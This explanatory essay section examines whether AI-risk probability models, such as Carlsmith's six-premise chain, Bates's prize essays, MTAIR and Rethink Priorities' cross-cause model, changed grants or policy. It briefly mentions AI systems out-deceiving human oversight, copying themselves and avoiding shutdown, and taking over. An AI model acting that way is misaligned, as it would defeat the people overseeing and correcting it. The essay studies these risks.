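A commenter objected that this gives the average researcher's contribution, but that someone choosing a career needs to know what one more researcher would add. The calculation's creator responded with a correction in which each new researcher contributes less than the one before. How quickly the contributions fall depends on how much a field half the size would achieve.

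With 300 researchers, for example, the average contribution is 0.033 percentage points. If half as many researchers would achieve three quarters as much, the next researcher adds about 0.009 points, or 27% of the average.

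## Evidence that the models changed decisions

Bates addressed his first essay to funders, the MTAIR team hoped to help people estimate the value of safety policies, and Rethink Priorities built the CCM for donors choosing between causes. A citation or prize doesn't show that a model changed a decision, because people can cite a model they don't believe and judges can reward one without acting on it. The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

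| Kind of evidence | What would establish it | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone cites or reuses the model | A later work that does so | MTAIR fitted distributions to people's estimates, as Bates had done in a similar way |
| The model wins a prize | An announcement | Bates's first essay |
| The model shifts somebody's stated probability | Estimates from before and after, with the model given as the reason | No public case |
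| The model changes a grant, budget or policy | An account from the people who made the decision | No public case for a model that uses the six premises |

### Bates's advice to funders

Bates, who wrote under the forum name Froolow, asked funding bodies to spend significantly more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. He thought the average risk had some academic interest but didn't help anyone design a strategy. He therefore wanted research money to move from estimating the overall probability of catastrophe to narrower questions, such as whether humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources from taking over. The PDF version gave first priority to the ease of alignment instead. He also wanted an expert in AI risk to study how a model's structure affects its result.

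He did not ask funders to spend less on safety. He thought most projects that were cost-effective before his essay would remain so, because the field was young and had plenty of good opportunities left. He added that he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had a 1.6% chance of killing him.

A funder who moved from the Future Fund's 15% to Bates's 1.6% would consider a project that removes a fixed share of the risk about one-ninth as valuable. A project that had been ten times as valuable as the funder required would still qualify. A funder who read the essay and kept making the same grants may therefore still have accepted it.

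### The contest that nobody judged

The Future Fund's contest could have been an unusually clear test of whether the models changed decisions, because the fund said in advance which probabilities would make it change direction. It offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million. One of the organisers told entrants that Carlsmith's probabilities seemed pretty reasonable, though the total was perhaps somewhat low. A convincing case for much higher or lower probabilities on the premises would probably change the organiser's mind. The organiser had found the reviews of the 2021 report helpful to varying degrees, but said they would not have won large prizes.

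Then the Future Fund's parent company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid, and encouraged entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest. The fund never reported what it thought of Bates's argument.

Rheingans-Yoo had not expected the essay to win a prize for changing the Future Fund's estimates. While working at the FTX Foundation, he told Bates that Bates would be "pleasantly surprised" by how much the fund already reasoned with distributions in its cost-benefit estimates. As a hint, he mentioned that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer of the 2021 report, was discussing improvements to Squiggle with its developers. If the fund already worked this way, Bates's main recommendation about method would have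 changed little there. But Rheingans-Yoo said his claim rested on non-public information, so outsiders could not check it.

He also observed that Bates's arithmetic mean of 9.65% was in line with the roughly 9% risk by 2100 implied by the fund's own figures. The comparison is flawed because the 9.65% is conditional on AGI being built and the 9% is not. The fund's comparable figure was 15%.

### A third prize from Open Philanthropy

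Open Philanthropy received 135 entries for its own contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists "Dissolving" as one of two third-prize winners, which received $25,000. The grant record, Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), also lists Bates as a recipient. His second essay, about the race between catastrophe and alignment, did not win. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to an argument that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years and to a critique of the use of evolution as evidence about AI.

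The prize doesn't show that the judges accepted the 1.6%. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and sometimes liked an entry for its clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. A different panel might reasonably have picked other winners. The announcement doesn't identify which parts of Bates's essay the judges found useful.

When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view. Even for the staff who judged the entries, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the staff, because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the organisation's outlook. Another reader was upset by the announcement because it looked as if Open Philanthropy had become less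 worried about AI at the worst possible moment.

This reply is the closest thing to direct evidence that one of the models had little effect. But it covers six entries together and does not rule out a modest change, or a large change in one person's view. Before the contest, the panellists' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. One panellist could have changed their estimate a lot within that range without outsiders being able to tell. Readers asked whether any entry had changed a panellist's mind, and how, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a second set of estimates with the results.

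The funder gave its strongest praise to a different kind of work, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) report on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", and the funder awarded the institute a separate $75,000 for the report. In December 2022, the funder had also recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research.

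Those grants came after Bates's essay and fit his advice to spend more on learning how large the risk is. But the tournament had already ended by then, and the announcement doesn't connect the grants with him. The funders may have reached the same conclusion independently.

The essay's page on Manifund, a funding website, lists a valuation of $1,000 and $0 raised.

### Oil platforms and AI

Martin and colleagues' article on MTAIR gives the Rigs-to-Reefs project as an example of what they hoped a model could do. Environmental groups, oil companies, marine biologists, fishermen, shipping interests and government agencies had been unable for decades to agree on how to decommission huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. According to the article, using a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the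 same plan. California's legislature then passed the plan into law almost unanimously, as bill AB 2503.

A change in the law is the strongest kind of evidence in the table above. But the account of it comes from advocates of this kind of modelling, and it doesn't separate the model's effect from the effect of the negotiations around it.

Nothing comparable followed the MTAIR model. The nearest equivalent was the workshop where PIBBSS fellows criticised the premises and recommended giving the outside views more weight. The workshop did not involve rival organisations trying to settle a dispute, and the fellows had no plan to accept or reject.

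MTAIR also gave them no policies to choose between. The organisations in California were deciding what to do with particular structures, and a legislature could enact their decision. MTAIR produces a probability of catastrophe, so a government considering a licensing rule would have to guess how the rule would affect each of the six sliders. Two officials could use the model to find exactly where they disagree, but they would still need a separate proposal to vote on.

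The team's long-term aim was a model closer to a decision tool, one that could estimate when transformative AI would arrive, how likely a given catastrophe was, and how likely a given approach was to prevent one. In the 2023 model, users supply their own estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. The model doesn't estimate how likely an approach is to prevent a catastrophe, which would be the most useful estimate for comparing policies.

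Bates told readers that repeating his survey would waste resources because MTAIR's work would be so much better, and that they should use his numbers only until the project gave a "definitive" view. But the published MTAIR model relied on answers from the people who had reviewed the 2021 report, so it did not provide the better survey data he had expected.

FTX's collapse had meanwhile removed a funder that was offering large sums for arguments about these probabilities. The effect on MTAIR's budget is unclear. Martin now describes himself as "formerly of the MTAIR project" and works on AI governance at Polaris Ventures. His departure doesn't show that the project closed, but the shorter chain and the companion model that he and his colleagues proposed have remained proposals.

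### Cowen asks for a model

Tyler Cowen made his complaint on Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk, in May 2023, about two years after Carlsmith's report became public and several months after Bates's first essay did. According to the episode's description, quoted in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, people who fear AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state. In the conversation, Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a model. He contrasted the lack of one with Covid-19 and climate change, where people can inspect the models, argue about their assumptions and test them against data.

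Either the people Cowen asked didn't know about Carlsmith's chain, or they (or Cowen) didn't think it counted. One puzzled forum member asked what Cowen wanted that was different in kind from Carlsmith's six steps. Another suggested that Cowen would probably like existing work on when funders should spend their money on AGI safety, but wouldn't know how to find it.

Cowen also made a stricter request, quoted in *Where's the foom?*, for the leading attempt at a refereed paper in a major science journal, with a formal model or calibration. The post compares this with earlier assessments of whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle collider might create dangerous black holes. Physicists could use established theory to approach those questions, whereas the inputs to Carlsmith's chain are mostly judgments about how people and future machines will behave.

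Some readers thought the demand was unreasonable for this subject. One imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a model to show that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten those of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who foresaw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about the invention of weapons.

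The commenter who claimed that MTAIR plausibly met Cowen's challenge was Samuel Dylan Martin, one of the model's creators, according to Brenton's *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*.

Cowen did react to a different model, a forum member's program in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once AI systems become better at deception than humans are at oversight. Its creator sent it to him and reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". This was a fair verdict because the program's behaviour came from its assumptions, and it would apply equally to a simulation of survey answers.

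The debate continued after the appearance of *AI 2027*, a detailed and better-known forecast. Cowen shared a critique of its modelling under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and argued that its creators should have submitted the forecast to a journal. One defender of this view said that peer review would have provided the same careful criticism before publication.

### Donors, governments and the cross-cause models

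No donor or grantmaker seems to have publicly reported moving money because of the CCM, and Rethink Priorities has not described such a change in its own spending. The CCM should have had the best chance of changing spending, because its purpose is to compare causes. Rethink Priorities advised users to put very little trust in the default inputs, which gave them a good reason for caution. A donor might still have entered different numbers and acted privately on the result.

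The newer model behind Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund affects real donations, which makes it the clearest case of practical use among the models discussed here. But neither it nor the CCM contains Carlsmith's premises, so its use is not evidence that those premises are useful.

There is also no public record of any government or auditor using a six-premise model to make a decision. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is a less clear case, because Carlsmith's colleagues there could have absorbed the argument from drafts and conversations long before anyone else built a model on it. But that influence would have come from the original report, and would not show that adding distributions, dates or expert weights had changed a grant.

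### Little influence, or influence out of sight

Sceptics of AI risk may want real-world demonstrations, which a new way of combining opinions about the six premises does not provide. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a project in which sceptical and concerned forecasters looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected to revise their views if real-world demonstrations confirmed those arguments. One of the most important questions due for an answer by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

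People who already take the risk seriously can have a different reason to ignore the models. One commenter assumed that the Future Fund hadn't based its estimates on the opinions of forum users, and concluded that sophisticated statistics about those opinions were unlikely to change its mind. Bates called this a fair criticism, but still thought a funder should work through its uncertainty before deciding that the uncertainty didn't matter. Another commenter said that specific arguments about what would happen, and why, would be much more persuasive than any model based on a survey.

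Judgment-based models can still be useful in principle. In a forum debate about forecasting research, one critic of the field acknowledged that large organisations rely heavily on methods that combine quantitative models with expert judgment. The specific difficulty with the six-premise models is that they estimate the size of a danger but not how any particular action would affect it.

The models may still have had more influence than the public record shows. Grantmakers often keep their cost-benefit estimates private, as the Future Fund did. Someone who used MTAIR might start asking about alignment and disempowerment separately without mentioning it in a grant report. A funder might also become more confident in an existing plan after using a model, which is useful but produces no change that outsiders can see.

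One reader of Open Philanthropy's announcement predicted that most of the work by the entrants and judges would be wasted, because the judges hadn't explained which points they had found useful and which they had rejected. Without that explanation, outsiders couldn't see any benefit either. FRI has a similar problem with its own research. In the debate about forecasting, an FRI representative defended citations as a reasonable measure for organisations with diffuse effects, and said FRI hoped to publish more case studies. The representative gave one example that FRI could discuss "relatively publicly", about a request for proposals on benchmarks. The creators of the six-premise models haven't published a case study of this kind.

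Private donors seldom explain their decisions, so a lack of reports from them is very little evidence about whether they used a model. Schukraft's reply to a reader is more informative, because he was asked directly about any change and played it down. A government that based a rule on one of these models would usually leave a written record, such as an impact assessment or a consultation document, so the absence of any is reasonable evidence that the models have had little direct effect on public policy.
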